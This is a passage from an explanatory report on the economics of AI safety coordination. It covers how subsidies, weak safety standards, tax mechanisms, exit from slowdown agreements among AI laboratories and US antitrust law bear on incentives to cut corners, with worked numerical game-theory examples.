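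If one developer fears a disaster more than its rival does, subsidizing the more careful developer often leads to less safety than subsidizing the other. The less careful developer reacts to falling behind by cutting corners, and the careful one may be unable to make up for it. Subsidizing the less careful developer instead reduces its pressure to hurry, and its careful rival is less willing to cut corners in response.

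### When a weak rule makes things worse

A safety standard can fail because it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, say for medical advice. The developer first brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise that level. Customers pay more for a safer product.

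In a simple case, revenue equals the final safety level, the two companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the amount by which it raises safety. Without any rule, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist then raises it to 0.5. A law requiring the specialist's product to have a safety of at least 0.4 would make the product less safe, even though it already exceeds that standard. The developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist has to reach 0.4 from any starting point. The specialist then raises safety to exactly 0.4.

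With these assumptions, different standards have the following results. The last column divides the highest total payoff that the two companies could reach together, 0.5, by the total that they actually get:

| Minimum safety | Safety when the developer finishes | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.33 |
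| **0.4 for the specialist** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2.08 |
| **1 for the specialist** | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 | 1.21 |
| **0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

A strict standard for the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer then contributes just enough to keep the specialist from giving up, and takes all the profit. With suitable standards for both, the companies reach their joint optimum and each earns more than it did without rules. Each would like the other to invest more in safety, but they couldn't reach this outcome by themselves, because once the developer has done its part, the specialist does better by investing less than it promised.

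Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak standard for the specialist backfires. They also prove that both companies are better off when both must meet standards slightly above the unregulated levels, which may be one reason AI companies ask for regulation. The model includes no race and no harm to the public, so it is more informative about ordinary product safety than about catastrophes. Still, a law that regulates only the hospitals and banks that use AI could lead the companies that build the models to do less about safety, and it would not affect those companies' race with each other.

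### An agreement that developers can leave

Taxes and subsidies can in theory remove the whole loss. Naghizadeh and Liu designed such a system for shared-security games. Each participant proposes how much everybody should spend on protection and what prices they should pay for it. A regulator adopts the average of the spending proposals and penalises disagreement. In equilibrium, all the proposals match the joint optimum, those who benefit from others' protection pay for it, and the taxes add up to zero. The regulator doesn't need to know anyone's costs or risks in advance, which would help greatly with AI. But Naghizadeh and Liu leave open whether participants would reach this equilibrium, and they assume that nobody can refuse to take part.

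That assumption is essential. At their joint optimum, the three developers who would each lose 100 in a catastrophe and whose safety spending adds up spend 5.7 in total, and the risk is 0.33%. If they share the spending equally, each one's spending and expected loss total 2.2, compared with an average of 2.5 without an agreement, so all three gain. But if one leaves and the other two do what is best for the pair, those two spend 5.3 in total and the risk is 0.5%. The developer that left spends nothing and has an expected loss of 0.5, so it is far better off outside the agreement.

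All three will stay in the agreement voluntarily only if it costs each of them no more than 0.5. Their expected losses already use up most of that, so together they would contribute at most 0.5 of the 5.7, and a government would have to pay the other 5.2. The public could gain much more than this. If a catastrophe would cost the public 10,000, the lower risk would save it about 67.

In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) prove that no system of taxes can guarantee the joint optimum, a balanced budget and voluntary participation in every security game. In one of their examples, a central user's protection also covers everyone else, while each of the others protects only itself and the central user. If there are five users who would each lose 100 in an attack, and protection costs 1 per unit, the central user would demand at least 0.81 to take part, but the other four would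 together pay no more than 0.2. A laboratory whose safety research all the others rely on could be in the same position as the central user.

The conflict is severe when a participant can leave and still enjoy the others' protection, but it can disappear when leaving would force a participant to protect itself. In the weakest-link version of the game with three developers, the least careful one sets the risk for all. If the other two each spend 4.6, a developer that left the agreement would still want to spend 4.6, because spending less would raise its own risk by more than it saved. Naghizadeh and Liu find that this no longer holds when there are enough participants in a smoothed version of the game, where everybody's spending affects the risk to some degree.

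An agreement to slow an AI race is harder to maintain than an agreement to share safety costs, because a company that leaves also gets a head start. Under Gan's payoff formula, if one laboratory left the common rule and raced at a 50% research share while the other two stayed, it would win the prize about 96% of the time and its expected payoff would rise by about 40%. The risk of catastrophe would rise from 6% to about 40%, and the two that stayed would lose roughly two thirds of their expected payoff.

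If its departure instead ended the agreement and all three raced from the start, the laboratory would get 70% less than by staying. This is a strong argument for a clause like Bova and colleagues' rule that everyone must sign, under which no company can count on the others' restraint after it leaves. But the others must notice the departure quickly and be willing to carry out the threat to race. In the game with three shared safety budgets, they wouldn't be willing, because the two remaining developers do better by continuing to cooperate than by giving up on cooperation, and the developer that left knows this.

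A government can avoid much of this by making the rule compulsory. Companies can't opt out of a law as easily as they can leave an agreement, although they may be able to move abroad. One country's law also doesn't bind another country's companies.

### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

When competitors agree to do less of something, their customers usually lose, and the same could be true of an AI slowdown. In the contest model from earlier, two companies compete for a prize of 100 and spend 25 each. By agreeing to spend nothing, they would save 50. If each unit they spent would have brought customers a benefit of 1.5, the customers would lose 75, and the agreement would cause a net loss of 25. But if the spending also carried a 2% risk of a disaster costing the public 5,000, the agreement would prevent an expected loss of 100 and bring a net gain of 75. The companies would save 50 in either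 case, so their support for a slowdown isn't evidence that the danger is real.

Unlike an ordinary cartel, which limits sales, Gan's common rule limits research. As laboratories cut the share of compute they use for research from 50% to almost nothing, the share that serves customers rises from 45% to nearly 95%. Customers would get more of today's AI but wait longer for better AI. Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain on balance.

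United States law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of any benefits. It judges others under the "rule of reason", by weighing their effects on competition. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies this more lenient test to qualifying research joint ventures and standards development. That might protect the companies when they write common testing standards. It is much less clear that it would protect an agreement to do less research, because the law behind the guidance is meant to help companies do research together.

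An appeal to safety may not be enough either. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back competition in developing pollution controls, and the case was settled. The carmakers' agreement allegedly delayed a technology that would have protected the public, whereas an AI slowdown would delay a dangerous one, but both involve rivals agreeing on the pace of research.

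Even the Accord may carry some legal risk. Gan cites an October 2026 warning by the law firm Crowell & Moring that the signatories' regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, although their commitments don't cover speed. An explicit agreement among the companies to limit research would carry more risk.

The companies would be safer asking for a common rule than agreeing on one themselves, because American law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would restrict competition. A legislature can also set a limit the companies wouldn't have chosen, such as one that is stricter about dangerous research and leaves them free to compete on price.
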